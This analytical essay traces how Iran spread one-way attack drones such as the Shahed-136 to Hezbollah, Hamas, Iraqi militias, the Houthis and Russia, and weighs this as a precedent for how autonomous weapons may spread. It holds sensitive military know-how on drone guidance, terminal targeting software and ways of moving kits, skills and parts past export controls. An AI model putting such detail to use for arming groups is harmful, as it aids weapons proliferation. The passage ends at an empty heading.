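# Lessons from Iranian drone proliferation for forecasting the spread of autonomous weapons

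## Iranian attack drones and autonomous weapons: the terms and the technology

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Iran has built drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s. From 2004 it supplied them, and later the skill to make them, to armed groups in Lebanon, Gaza, Iraq and Yemen, and from 2022 to Russia. The best known is the Shahed-136, a small propeller-driven aircraft that flies to a point chosen before launch and explodes there. Analysts call this kind of weapon a one-way attack drone. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, detects, selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. The first Shaheds could not do that, but their spread is one of the best-documented recent cases of a cheap, accurate weapon moving from a single state to many users, so it is an obvious precedent for judging how fast autonomous weapons will spread.

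The conflict database ACLED recorded 140 drone incidents in 2016 and more than 58,000 in 2025, according to *Beyond the Axis*, a study of Iran and its allies by The Century Foundation, an American think tank. Much of the increase comes from the war in Ukraine, where Russia launches thousands of Iranian-designed drones each month and Ukraine strikes back with drones of its own.

### Iran's Revolutionary Guards and their allies

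The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps supplies the drones. Iran's new rulers formed this military force from smaller armed factions after the 1979 revolution, and it exists alongside the regular army. Its foreign arm, the Quds Force, recruits, trains and equips groups abroad, which makes Iran their patron.

Four sets of clients matter most. The Guards formed Hezbollah out of Lebanese Shia factions after Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982. Hamas, a Sunni Palestinian movement, has governed Gaza for most of the period since 2007. In Iraq the Guards back several Shia militias. Kata'eb Hezbollah, which is separate from the Lebanese group, is among the closest to Iran. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement, seized the capital, Sana'a, in 2014. Iran and these groups call themselves the Axis of Resistance. Opposition to Israel and the United States unites them more than any shared creed, since few of them accept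 Iran's doctrine of clerical rule.

The Century Foundation describes a group's rise within this network as a "capability ladder" with five stages: cultivate, fight, strike, build, expand. Most groups stall in the early stages. Those that reach "strike" receive long-range weapons, including one-way attack drones, and those that reach "build" make their own. Russia is outside the ladder because it is a state that bought finished drones and then the means to produce them. In February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with missiles and thousands of drones.

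### How a Shahed-136 works

The Shahed-136 is about 3.5 metres long, with a triangular wing some 2.5 metres across, and weighs around 200 kilograms. A short-burning rocket launches it from a rail or a truck and then drops away. A small piston engine at the tail then drives it at about 180 kilometres an hour, with a noise that led Ukrainians to call it a flying moped. The nose holds a warhead of 20 to 50 kilograms.

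The launch crew enters the target's coordinates before launch. In flight, the drone navigates by two methods that compensate for each other's weaknesses. An inertial navigation unit estimates position from measurements of the drone's acceleration and turning, but small errors accumulate and the estimate drifts. A satellite receiver, using GPS or its Russian counterpart GLONASS, corrects the drift. When the drone reaches the stored coordinates, it dives. OSMP's *Shahed-131 & -136 UAVs*, a guide from an online archive of identified munitions, describes the weapon as essentially a guided missile that nobody can pilot remotely.

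Estimates of the Shahed-136's range differ by more than a factor of two. *Shahed-131 and 136*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives 1,000 to 2,500 kilometres. In RUSI's *Russia's Iranian-Made UAVs*, the missile specialist Uzi Rubin estimates 1,350 to 1,500 kilometres, about the distance from Iran to Israel. He started from the smaller Shahed-131, which most analysts credit with about 900 kilometres, and calculated from the Shahed-136's dimensions that it holds 35 to 50 per cent more fuel, depending on where the fuel sits. Janes reported that the Revolutionary Guards advertised 2,500 kilometres on a poster beside the drone at an exhibition in Qom. The US Defense Intelligence Agency uses the same figure. Warhead weight probably accounts for some of the gap, because a heavier warhead leaves less room for fuel. Even at the lowest estimate, the drone could reach oil plants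 and power stations in a neighbouring country.

The drone's price matters more than its range. Most estimates fall between $20,000 and $50,000, though Ukrainian intelligence recently put the Russian-made version, the Geran-2, at about $70,000. Rubin compares the drone's price with roughly $2 million for an American Tomahawk cruise missile and a reputed $13 million for Russia's Kh-101. Iran kept the cost down with a simple composite airframe, an engine copied from a German design for light civilian aircraft, and commercial-grade electronics. Many of these parts are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and export controls are poor at stopping them.

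Rubin calls the Shahed a slow cruise missile with a propeller, and NATO's definition supports him. *Missiles, Drones, and Missile-Drones*, published by Missile Matters, points out that NATO counts as a missile any munition that moves under its own power and follows a guided path, which includes the Shahed. It differs from an ordinary cruise missile only in degree. It flies at a fraction of the speed, has cruder guidance and carries about a tenth of the explosive, so each one is easier to shoot down and does less damage, but its owner can afford to lose most of them. CFR's *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, an analysis of the 2026 war, calls this combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass", which until recently only rich states could buy.

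### Loitering munitions, FPV drones and large armed drones

Three other kinds of armed drone appear in the same news reports, often under the same names.

| Type | Who steers it | Reach | After the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Nobody after launch; it follows stored coordinates | Hundreds to thousands of kilometres | Destroyed | Shahed-136 |
| Loitering munition | An operator who watches video and picks the target in flight | Usually tens of kilometres | Destroyed | Switchblade (US) |
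| First-person-view (FPV) drone | A pilot, continuously, through goggles or a screen | Short, around the front line | Usually destroyed | Ukrainian quadcopters |
| Large armed surveillance drone | A crew on the ground, by radio or satellite | Long, with many hours in the air | Returns to base | Mohajer-6 (Iran), Reaper (US) |

People confuse the one-way attack drone with the loitering munition most often. Luftlage's *Networking the Shahed* draws the line at the radio link. A loitering munition carries a camera, sends pictures down and takes commands back, so its operator can go after a lorry that has moved. The link also ties it to a ground station, which without relays limits it to several tens of kilometres. A one-way attack drone has no such tie and can cross a country, but it can hit only what stays where it was when someone typed in the coordinates. (Some Geran-2s have carried cameras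 and data links since 2025, which blurs the line.)

Not everyone uses these terms this way. James Page, in RUSI's *Clear Warning* (2026), calls the Shahed-136 a loitering munition and reserves "drone" for aircraft that return. Drone Wars' *Small drones, big problem* treats loitering munitions as one type of one-way attack drone. Usage will probably stay unsettled. Luftlage's distinction is more useful for studying autonomy because it depends on whether anyone or anything searches for a target after launch, which did not happen with the early Shahed.

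Large armed drones have spread differently. Iran makes several, including the Shahed-129, which, unlike the one-way Shahed models, carries small bombs or missiles, carries out surveillance and returns to land. Iran has supplied aircraft of this class to friendly states. They are hard to build and complicated to fly. *Uninhabited Middle East* (2026), a survey by the London institute IISS, notes that Iran itself still depends on smuggled Austrian engines for them and struggles to get good sensors. FPV drones, by contrast, are largely off-the-shelf products. They suit a front line, where the pilot is a few kilometres from the target, but lack the range to hit a refinery in the next country.

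### Five steps of autonomy

Press reports use the word "autonomous" for very different machines, and people in Ukraine often use it for any drone with some self-steering. The American military defines the term more narrowly. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that the military's directive on the subject defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The definition depends on whether a person or the weapon chooses the target. Several other abilities fall between having no choice at all and meeting this definition, and a drone can have any one of them without the others.

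Flight to fixed coordinates is the simplest kind of guidance, and the early Shahed-136 is an example. A planner picks a target on a map, such as a power station, and the drone arrives hours later whether or not the station is still running, because it has no sensor to detect the difference. However, Rubin wrote that the Shahed carried a commercial communication device able to receive new target coordinates. In July 2021 a drone of the Shahed type hit a moving tanker, the *Mercer Street*, and Rubin could not explain how. Some early Shaheds may therefore have received updates in flight, though a person would still have sent them.

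The pilot of an FPV (first-person-view) drone steers it remotely into a target such as a trench, using live video from its camera, and makes every choice up to the last second. The weakness is the radio link, which electronic warfare (jamming or faking the signals a drone relies on) can cut just before impact.

Engineers developed terminal guidance largely to deal with the last second of flight. A person still chooses the target. The pilot marks a tank on the screen, and software then keeps it in the middle of the picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails. A March 2025 CSIS paper, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, reported that such software could lock on from about a kilometre away in combat, and that self-steering raised the share of successful strikes from 10 to 20 per cent to 70 to 80 per cent. Manufacturers have reasons to quote good numbers,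 but even half that gain would let the same pilot do far more damage with the same drones.

Image-based navigation solves a separate problem, which is locating the drone when satellite signals are missing or false. A camera photographs the ground, and software compares the pictures with stored images of the route. Cruise missiles have done something similar for decades. IISS's *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine* (2026) describes how better hardware and software have now made the method usable on small, cheap drones, although changes in the terrain and low-level flight still cause problems. Investigators reportedly found a small computer for processing images on board an Iranian-made Shahed in 2025. A drone with this ability may still fly to the same fixed coordinates as before.

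Autonomous targeting is the last of the five. A commander assigns the drone a stretch of road and a category of target, such as armoured vehicles, and it attacks whatever the software classes as a match, without anyone approving the particular vehicle. Ukrainian sources have claimed this capability for GOGOL-M, a drone that carries FPV drones towards the front, but IISS found few confirmed details. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones in 2025 that still needed a person to identify the target. By mid-2026 RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, was reporting that AI guidance had removed the need for a link between drone and operator. That is a large change on the battlefield, but it does not show whether software chose the target, since terminal guidance also works without a link once the pilot has marked a target.

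A drone that flies without contact with its operator does not necessarily choose its own target. The early Shahed needed no operator in flight, but it did not select targets. Iran developed the Shahed-131 by copying Israel's Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar transmissions, and adding satellite navigation. The Harpy comes much closer to the American definition of an autonomous weapon than the Shahed-131 does, because it attacks a radar in response to the radar's transmissions. The Saudi armed forces displayed debris of the Shahed-131 after the 2019 attack on the kingdom's oil plants, and Rubin notes that it included no optical sensor. The version that later armed militias and a great power did not search for targets.

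### Five things that can spread

Diffusion is the spread of a weapon and of the ability to use and make it. The term covers several processes, because one actor can pass another a finished weapon, a kit, a blueprint, a skill or software.

A finished weapon works on arrival and requires the least from its recipient. It is also bulky, easy to recognise and usable only once, so the owner depends on further deliveries. Finished weapons are therefore easier to supply across short, friendly borders. The Century Foundation suggests that Iraqi militias have kept using Iranian-made drones partly because the Guards can bring them directly across the border.

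Kits make more sense where a patron has to move goods past hostile navies. The Iran Primer's *Houthi Explainer* reports that the Houthis made drones locally from Iranian components and ordinary commercial parts. The Washington Times (2024) summarised a US intelligence report that described them doing the same with missiles, which they assembled and repainted under their own names. Parts are harder to spot among normal trade than a complete weapon, but the receiver needs a workshop and skilled workers.

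Border searches are unlikely to stop the transfer of drone blueprints, but a recipient's manufacturing capacity limits what it can build from them. Iran gave Russia the manufacturing know-how for the Shahed-136, and Russia put the drone into mass production. The Houthis, who have far less industry, managed to localise only simpler designs such as the Sammad, IISS reports.

Skill spreads slowly because people have to learn it, through courses that can last months and from advisers who stay for years. It is also the hardest thing to take back. Iran and its allies ran drone training at bases in Syria until the Assad government fell in December 2024. The bases closed, but the trainees had already gone home to Yemen, Iraq and Lebanon.

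Software is the newest item, and it spreads differently from the rest. KSE Institute's *Harnessing Ukraine's Drone Innovations* (2025) describes each Ukrainian drone type as a modular platform to which makers add functions as needed. They add guidance software this way, on a compact module that fits many airframes. Developers build much of it on free, open-source image-recognition programs. The software also replaces some of the piloting skill that used to spread slowly. CSIS found that soldiers learned to operate self-guiding drones in half an hour to a day, while manual piloting took many hours of flying.

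CSIS reported that an opponent could copy new hardware within weeks, while encrypted software took much longer to copy. Target-recognition models also become less accurate as the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys, so they need a steady supply of new battlefield images. Free software may give an armed group a system that roughly works, but to keep it working, the group would need data from its own war or from a patron willing to share it.

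Iranian one-way attack drones took roughly two decades to spread from Iran to several armed groups, a great power and a growing list of imitators that includes the United States. The forecasting question is whether autonomous targeting will spread among armed groups and mid-tier states (those with some arms industry but without the research base of the United States or China) along the same routes and at a similar pace, or faster because so much of it is software. This spread will be harder to observe than the Shahed's was. Century's researchers could treat a recognisable Iranian airframe in a group's hands as evidence of contact with Iran's network. A camera and a chip in the wreckage are much weaker evidence of autonomous targeting, because the same parts can serve a drone whose pilot marked the target or one whose software picked it.

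## 2004 onwards: Iran teaches Hezbollah, Hamas and Iraqi militias

Iran began building drones in the 1980s because it could not keep a modern air force flying. The shah had bought American fighters, tanks and helicopters, but after the 1979 revolution the new government could no longer buy spare parts for them. Many pilots training abroad also chose not to come home, as Michael Rubin (2020) recounts in *A Short History of the Iranian Drone Program*. Iraq invaded in 1980.

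Midway through the Iran-Iraq war, the Revolutionary Guards started a drone programme from scratch. Farzin Nadimi of The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says they wanted a way out of the stalemate at the front and couldn't buy equipment abroad because of foreign export restrictions. Their engineers mounted rocket launchers under the wings of early prototypes, which did too poorly in tests to reach the battlefield. Douglas Barrie, an aerospace specialist at IISS, gives cost as another reason in the United States Institute of Peace's *Overview* of Iran's drone fleet. Iran was losing many crewed aircraft, whereas a downed drone cost roughly as much as a radio-controlled model and left no captured pilot to recover. Barrie thinks the first Ababil, a drone from that war, was already a cheap attack weapon. If he is right, Iran's interest in one-way attack is nearly as old as its drone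 programme.

Giving drones away served other purposes. *The Iran Threat Network (ITN)*, a RAND study by Tabatabai, Martini and Wasser, traces Iran's reliance on foreign armed groups to its weak conventional forces. Such groups let Iran hurt the United States, Israel or Saudi Arabia without a conventional war, and deny responsibility. Barrie adds that exports give Iran influence over the recipients and a "battle lab" for testing its designs. The drones were also cheap relative to their effect, since a group with no aircraft gains far more from a crude drone than a state with an air force does. By early 2024 Iran had passed drones or drone technology to at least five countries and seven militias, according to USIP's *Iran's Drone Exports Worldwide*. Hezbollah was the first recipient.

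### The Mirsad-1 flight

On 7 November 2004 Hezbollah flew a small surveillance drone, the Mirsad-1, over the northern Israeli town of Nahariya. The Israeli army watched the whole flight but could not bring the drone down. Hezbollah said the drone had returned "safe and sound" (*Hezbollah flies drone over Israel*, Dawn, 2004), but it had crashed off the Lebanese coast. The Century Foundation counts this as the first known military use of a drone by a nonstate group.

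Accounts differ on what Iran supplied. Israeli sources reported eight drones and about 30 Lebanese operators trained near Isfahan, according to *Terrorists Develop Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004), by the Russian arms-control researcher Eugene Miasnikov. Five months later, a Lebanese businessman told American diplomats that Iran had sent three drones, according to a secret cable from the U.S. Embassy in Beirut, *Syrian Intelligence May Have Worked With Hizballah on UAV Launchings* (2005). He said one had crashed in November, another had arrived with a mechanical defect, and only the third, which flew over Israel on 11 April 2005, still worked.

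The Century Foundation, which relies on this cable, writes that Hezbollah needed an Iranian technician to repair the defective drone. The embassy recorded only that the repair was beyond Hezbollah's technical capability. Help presumably had to come from Iran, but the cable mentions no technician. The businessman's information was also second-hand, from officers in the Lebanese army and in Amal, another Shia movement. They said Syrian intelligence officers had prompted the April flight to coincide with a meeting between the Israeli prime minister and the American president. If they were right, Tehran did not decide alone when its drones flew.

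Sources disagree even on the type of aircraft. Nadimi calls it identical to the Ababil-2, an Iranian design of the early 1990s, while FAS's *Hezbollah and the Use of Drones as a Weapon of Terrorism* describes it as an updated Mohajer, which belongs to a different Iranian family. Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, denied any Iranian connection and said his group developed its own drones. Miasnikov doubted this claim but did not rule it out, because he calculated that a few model-aircraft enthusiasts could build a capable drone from parts on open sale.

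Miasnikov's point about parts was sound, but Hezbollah's progress was slow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel shoots down drone, Hezbollah denies it's theirs* counted only six flights into Israel that the group had admitted between November 2004 and April 2013, three of them during the July 2006 war. If the businessman was right that Hezbollah could not repair a drone in 2005, it was unlikely to design one, whatever parts it could buy, because it lacked people with the skills.

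### Roadside bombs, delivered and then taught

At about the same time, Iran and Hezbollah were spreading a simpler weapon in Iraq, the explosively formed penetrator (EFP), which is a roadside bomb that can pierce an armoured vehicle. The Century Foundation traces their later method with drones to EFPs. Hezbollah used EFPs against Israeli forces in the early 2000s, and Iraqi Shia militias later used them against American troops. Iran denied supplying the bombs.

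*Iranian Strategy in Iraq* (2008), a study by Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman for the Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) at West Point, found that veterans of the Badr Corps were part of a network delivering weapons to militants in Iraq. Iran had armed the Corps, an Iraqi force, while it was in exile. One of the veterans, Abu Mustafa al-Sheibani, was the first major smuggler of EFPs.

Iran also trained Iraqi fighters. Captured militants described well-organised courses in Iran, and CTC found that recruits had to be able to read and write. One captured leader said he looked for recruits with maturity, stamina and organisational skills. Iran left some of the teaching to Hezbollah. Ali Musa Daqduq, a Hezbollah veteran, went to Iraq in 2006 to teach fighters how to make bombs and run small cells, and coalition forces captured him in spring 2007.

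In 2008 the head of the Pentagon's office for countering roadside bombs acknowledged that most EFPs in Iraq now came from local workshops. The Century Foundation treats local production as a milestone because it requires machinists, engineers and commercial suppliers, and a network of fighters and civilians that must be kept secret. A group that manages this has shown that it can recruit beyond its own circle, which it will need to do again for drones.

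Some reports suggest that teaching started early and ran alongside the deliveries, rather than following them. Common Dreams (2007) reported that Iraqi machine shops had been producing EFPs for years by the time the American command blamed the Quds Force in January 2007, and that the Mahdi Army, the militia of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, had learned the technique from Hezbollah. Militarist Monitor's *Whose EFPs?* cites reports that Shia fighters were copying Hezbollah's methods from early 2005 and that Hezbollah had trained as many as 2,000 Mahdi Army men in Lebanon. Both outlets were arguing against the American government's case for blaming Iran, but their accounts need only be partly right for the teaching to have overlapped with the deliveries.

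Other officers told reporters that nobody could produce an EFP in a garage, according to the U.S. Army's *Extremists use Iranian weapons, Iraq command spokesman says*. The same Pentagon official, Lieutenant General Thomas Metz, said that Iran had stopped supplying the bombs and that American forces were finding 12 to 20 a month, down from 60 to 80 earlier in the year, according to Federal News Network's *Iran Halts EFPs*. When imports stop, the local share rises even if local workshops make no more than before, and the steep fall in the total suggests that they did not make up the difference. Iraqi militias had learned to make EFPs by 2008, but on a far smaller scale than Iran had supplied them.

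Sunni insurgents, who were outside Iran's network, also started making their own versions of the armor-piercing bombs. Morgan (2008), in *Iraq Sunni insurgents turn to armor-piercing bombs*, reported that American forces first found these versions in 2007 and considered them crude. The insurgents could copy the idea from example alone, but they did not match the workmanship.

The United States responded by spending billions of dollars on jamming equipment, surveillance and raids on the bomb networks, and American casualties fell. A former army bomb-disposal specialist told The Century Foundation that the threat to American troops ended only when they left.

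### The five stages of the capability ladder

The Century Foundation's capability ladder generalises from this history. In the first stage, "cultivate", the Guards or an established ally make many small investments and expect most to fail, like a venture capital firm. They look for ambitious people outside the existing elite. In Lebanon the Guards passed over Amal, which already had a Syrian patron, and recruited its splinter groups and young men without property or status.

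At the fight stage, recruits receive military training, which now covers the use of small FPV drones for surveillance. The best go to Lebanon or Iran for advanced courses, and advisers may then work beside a group's leaders. The courses include lessons in Iranian ideology, which rarely convert anyone but help the trainers pick commanders they can trust.

Iran reserves the long-range weapons of the strike stage for groups that fight well, share enough of its politics and hold enough territory to store and launch them. Groups at the build stage work from imported parts. They may cross what The Century Foundation calls the "capability tipping point", when so many people have the skills and supplier contacts that losing one engineer or buyer no longer stops production. In the last stage, expand, a group trains others. Hezbollah was the first to reach this stage, followed by the Houthis.

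### Who climbed and who did not

Hezbollah took the longest to develop its drones, needing ten years to get from one working aircraft to regular armed use with generous Iranian support. Hassan Lakkis took charge of the programme after the 2006 war, according to ABC News' *The threat Israel didn't foresee*, and led it until gunmen killed him near Beirut in 2013. By 2014 Hezbollah had a dedicated drone base at Baalbek, in eastern Lebanon, and was carrying out its own armed drone strikes in Syria. *Hezbollah's Drone Program Sets Precedents for Non-State Actors* reports that the group used the Syrian war to test and improve its aircraft. By estimates from the early 2020s, it had more than 2,000 drones, many of them home-built, and it carried out about 1,500 drone attacks between 2023 and 2025.

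Hamas learned to build its own weapons because a blockade stopped most finished ones from reaching Gaza after Hamas took control in 2007. Iran responded with months-long courses for Hamas engineers who had studied physics or chemistry. The engineers went home able to design weapons and find materials themselves. Around 2012, Hamas began making its own version of an Iranian long-range rocket it had previously smuggled in. Its Shehab drone is a scaled-down copy of Iran's Ababil, with a shorter range that was enough for Hamas because Israel borders Gaza.

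The Iraqi militias closest to Iran have not gone beyond using drones for strikes. They have launched hundreds at Israel and the Gulf states since war began in February 2026, mostly Shahed-101s, a smaller relative of the Shahed-136. To explain why they went no further, The Century Foundation points to their unusually close ties to Iran, as well as the easy supply across the border. It describes Kata'eb Hezbollah as almost a directly controlled wing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

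The Guards formed the Fatemiyoun from Afghan Shia recruits in 2013 and 2014 and sent them to dangerous fronts in Syria. The Guards never let the force develop its own management or learn to produce weapons. Its commanders seem to have accepted the relationship. In an open letter that Tabatabai and colleagues cite, the commanders described fighting under the command of the Quds Force's chief and Iran's supreme leader.

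| Group | Highest stage | Iran's access | Home territory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Expand | Through Syria until 2024, with growing interception after 2006 | Much of southern Lebanon |
| Hamas | Build | Blockaded from 2007 | Gaza |
| Kata'eb Hezbollah and allied Iraqi militias | Strike | Open land border | Iraq, as part of a state-sanctioned force |
| Fatemiyoun | Fight | Direct, in Syria | None |

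The groups that learned to build drones held their own territory and had a supply line under threat. The Houthis, who took Yemen's capital and then came under a Saudi-led blockade, also fit this pattern. Political trust seems to matter earlier, when Iran decides whom to help. Southern separatists in Yemen, whom Iran courted between 2011 and 2014, say they received little military help once it was clear they did not share its outlook.

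The Century Foundation uses a longer list of five factors. *Organisational capacity* covers a group's discipline, its leaders and its ability to govern civilians. *Network reach* is its success in recruiting engineers, traders and smugglers from outside its trusted core. *Material constraints* include the land it holds, its supply routes and its workshops. *Ideological and relational fit* is the trust between group and patron. *Context* covers outside events, such as an invasion or new sanctions, that can lead a patron to invest more. These factors affect one another. For example, a group that governs territory meets more traders and engineers, and a war may make Iran readier to trust it with better weapons.

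### Forty training courses, 2010 to 2024

The evidence that Iran's allies became teachers comes mainly from a Century Foundation list of about forty drone-training events, compiled from press reports, military intelligence assessments and interviews. In 2010 every known course took place in Iran under Iranian instructors. Courses in Lebanon and Syria began in 2011. From 2015 half of the courses took place outside Iran, and Hezbollah ran or helped to run courses for other groups. By the early 2020s trainers from allied groups led a growing share, though Iran's Revolutionary Guards usually supervised. In 2024 Hezbollah taught Russian soldiers in Syria to use Iranian one-way attack drones, while the Houthis were reportedly training the Somali group al-Shabaab and factions in Sudan.

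The list has forty events in fifteen years, fewer than three a year, so a few unreported courses could change the early percentages. Its coverage is probably also uneven, because foreign intelligence services and local informants watched Syria closely, while a course inside an Iranian base has few outside witnesses. Some of the apparent move abroad may therefore be due to better reporting.

The direction is still believable, because Hezbollah instructors were already teaching Iraqi fighters in the 2000s. Yemenis who dealt with both Hezbollah and Iranian officers found the Iranians heavy-handed, whereas one tribal figure called the Hezbollah team "flexible enough for the Houthis and rigid enough for the Iranians". Once an ally can teach others, weapons can spread without Iran being present at every later transfer.

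### Does the ladder predict, or only describe?

The study draws on two years of fieldwork, more than 250 interviews with officials, group members, businesspeople and analysts, and purpose-built databases of arms seizures, drone transfers, sanctions and training. It also uses ship tracking and documents in English, Arabic, Farsi and Hebrew. Few other accounts of Iran's network are based on comparable access. But outsiders cannot check many of its important claims, which depend on anonymous officials, several of them from governments hostile to Iran.

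The Century Foundation presents the ladder as a way to identify groups at risk of becoming the next Hezbollah or Houthis. The researchers strengthened this claim by also studying the Fatemiyoun, the Iraqi militias and the Yemeni separatists, which were less successful. But they explained each outcome after it had happened, and they did not set thresholds or weights for the five factors. Two analysts could therefore apply the list to the same group and reach opposite forecasts.

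Material constraints best illustrate the difficulty of forecasting. Hamas learned to build drones because it was cut off from supplies, while the Iraqi militias were well supplied and so did not learn. Yet the Houthis benefit from controlling ports, which helps them bring in parts. Because hardship can either help or hinder a group, it can be used to explain any outcome afterwards, but it can't be used to forecast one unless someone specifies in advance how much helps and how much is crippling.

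The stages also do not always come in order. Hamas was making simple rockets around 2001, before it received Iran's longer-range ones. Hezbollah was training other groups in the 2000s, when it could barely maintain its own drones. Iraqi militias passed the supposed test of readiness by making EFPs, but nearly two decades later the ones closest to Iran still depend on Iranian drones. The Century Foundation acknowledges that progress is not linear. The stages may work better as a checklist of abilities that tend to accumulate than as a sequence.

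The study's evidence on its lowest case, the Afghan Fatemiyoun, is mixed. It reports that they received no advanced weapons instruction, but it also lists them among the groups that Quds Force experts trained at the Syrian drone sites, and its notes cite a 2022 report of Fatemiyoun drone courses. Both can be true if the Afghans learned only to fly small surveillance drones, which is now part of basic training. In that case, a report that a group has had "drone training" is weak evidence of whether its patron means to arm it further.

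The claim about a tipping point depends heavily on Hezbollah's recovery. Israel said it had destroyed more than two-thirds of the group's rockets and drones in 2023 and 2024. The fall of the Assad government then closed Hezbollah's main supply route, yet in 2026 the group fought much better than expected. But The Century Foundation also cites an Israeli admission from April 2026 that the army had overestimated the damage, so some of the apparent rapid rebuilding may have been stock that Israel never hit.

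Other analysts give Tehran a larger role. Tabatabai and colleagues wrote that Iran exercised near-complete control over tens of thousands of allied fighters and had much looser ties with tens of thousands more. They sort groups by what Iran wants from them, such as attacks on American forces, rather than by what they can do. According to a report for USIP, however, Hezbollah and other recipients "are not mere proxies" and influence Iranian policy themselves. CTC took a position between these two, describing the Iraqi militias as "supported but not precisely controlled".

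These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different groups and different kinds of help. Iran has the most control over finished weapons. Metz thought that Iran's leaders had decided to stop the EFP shipments, and discoveries in Iraq fell within months. Iran has less control over knowledge it has already shared. It froze relations with Hamas after the group backed the Syrian uprising in 2012, but Hamas remained armed and its engineers kept what they had learned. Hamas evidently still wanted a patron, though, and neither Qatar nor Turkey would arm it. By 2017 it had reconciled with Iran.

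Software for autonomous targeting would fall between these two cases. A patron could not take back a copy, but it could withhold later updates. Groups that already build drones would be the most likely to install such software themselves, while the Iraqi militias would probably depend on Iran to supply it.

The fairest test of the ladder is still to come. The Century Foundation names al-Shabaab and Islamist factions in Sudan's armed forces as the groups to watch. Its warning signs are al-Shabaab using Iranian-designed EFPs or shooting down American Predator drones, and the Sudanese factions using the Safaroog, a drone that closely resembles the Ababil, in battle. The study gives no dates or probabilities. If either group starts building long-range drones after Houthi training, that would support the model. If groups without such a teacher build them just as fast, using commercial parts and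 online instruction, Miasnikov's 2004 forecast would prove more accurate.

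## 2010 to 2019: what researchers expected of drone proliferation

Political scientists became interested in the spread of drones more because of American air strikes than because of Hezbollah's flights. The United States carried out about 50 counterterrorism strikes with drones from 2001 to 2008 and about 450 from 2009 to 2014, according to *Drones unlikely to change balance of power between countries, scholar finds*, an article from Stanford's CISAC. Scholars wanted to know who would get armed drones next, how soon, and whether their spread would change the balance of power. Most expected drones to spread slowly and have modest effects. AI researchers and some security analysts warned that cheap armed machines would soon reach militias and terrorists.

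### Money and organisational change

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed the general theory, which he called adoption-capacity theory. In *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind his 2010 book of the same name, he argued that the spread of any military innovation depends on the money and organisational change needed to adopt it. A navy that wants aircraft carriers, for example, must buy ships and planes, rewrite its doctrine and promote a new kind of officer. A state that lacks the money or cannot make the changes can try to counter the weapon, ally with a state that has it, or stay neutral. Expensive weapons should therefore spread slowly and mostly to rich states. Weapons that require major organisational change should favour flexible organisations, which may be newcomers.

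Horowitz tested the theory on cases ranging from British naval innovations to suicide bombing. Suicide bombing costs little but is hard for a group with settled habits to take up, so he expected younger groups to adopt it more readily than older ones. Al Qaeda was young and had money, weapons and committed members, yet it sent people to Hezbollah to learn the technique.

In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli re-examined the suicide-bombing case and found that it did not support Horowitz's theory. In a later exchange on H-Diplo, an online forum for historians and political scientists, they argued that a group's size was a better measure of its flexibility than its age, which Horowitz had used. They offered a tactical explanation instead, that groups turn to suicide bombing when they face an enemy with far better technology. Applied to drones, Horowitz's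 account implies that forecasters should look at what a group is able to manage, while the Gillis' account implies that they should look at the enemy it is fighting.

Adoption-capacity theory's forecast for drones depends on the type of drone, because drones differ so much in cost and in the organisation they need. The theory implies that the Reaper, a large American armed drone which needs satellite links, trained crews and intelligence staff, would spread slowly, while one-way attack drones, which a launch crew can use with a set of coordinates, would spread fast.

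### Factories, satellites and ground crews

The Gillis studied advanced drones and became the firmest sceptics of proliferation. In a 2014 draft, which the law professor Kenneth Anderson excerpted on the Lawfare website (Anderson (2014), in *Readings*), they divided the difficulty of fielding drones into three challenges. The "platform" challenge is designing and building the aircraft. The "component" challenge is obtaining parts such as suitable missiles, and it is the only one that cheap parts on the world market solve. The "complement" challenge is providing everything else a working drone force needs, including infrastructure, doctrine and trained people.

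Their published article, *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), tested the argument on loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), in The Diplomat, added the examples of France and Turkey. France had funded several programmes from the late 1990s to imitate American and Israeli drones, but gave up in 2013 and bought the Reaper. Turkey had not managed to build an equivalent of the Predator, the Reaper's simpler predecessor. The Gillis admitted that they knew little about Iranian models but doubted them, because Iran had often displayed fake weapons.

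More than 80 countries already had drones, but the Gillis compared that figure to counting trains without considering the length of the track. Most countries had no communications satellites, so they could not operate drones much beyond 100 kilometres. Iraq's first drone strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters. The Gillis concluded that "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field drones capable of affecting the global balance of power, and that armed groups would get better value from mortars and car bombs. The 2014 draft extended the argument to autonomous weapons and called fears about their spread "likely exaggerated".

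The French evidence is sound for France, but it applies to poorer buyers only if they also want long-range surveillance close to the American standard. A militia willing to accept a slow, disposable aircraft that cannot see its target faces a much easier industrial task. The Gillis partly addressed this objection by including loitering munitions, which are also disposable, but unlike one-way attack drones, loitering munitions have to find their targets.

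They also defined "drone warfare" as the systematic use of drones to affect the outcome of battles, which excluded the scattered strikes by Iraq, Nigeria and Pakistan. That standard is reasonable, but it means that many countries could acquire and use armed drones without disproving the thesis. Their two arguments were not fully reconciled either. If weak groups adopt suicide bombing to overcome technologically superior enemies, the same motive could lead them to drones, unless mortars and car bombs work just as well.

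### How much armed drones would matter

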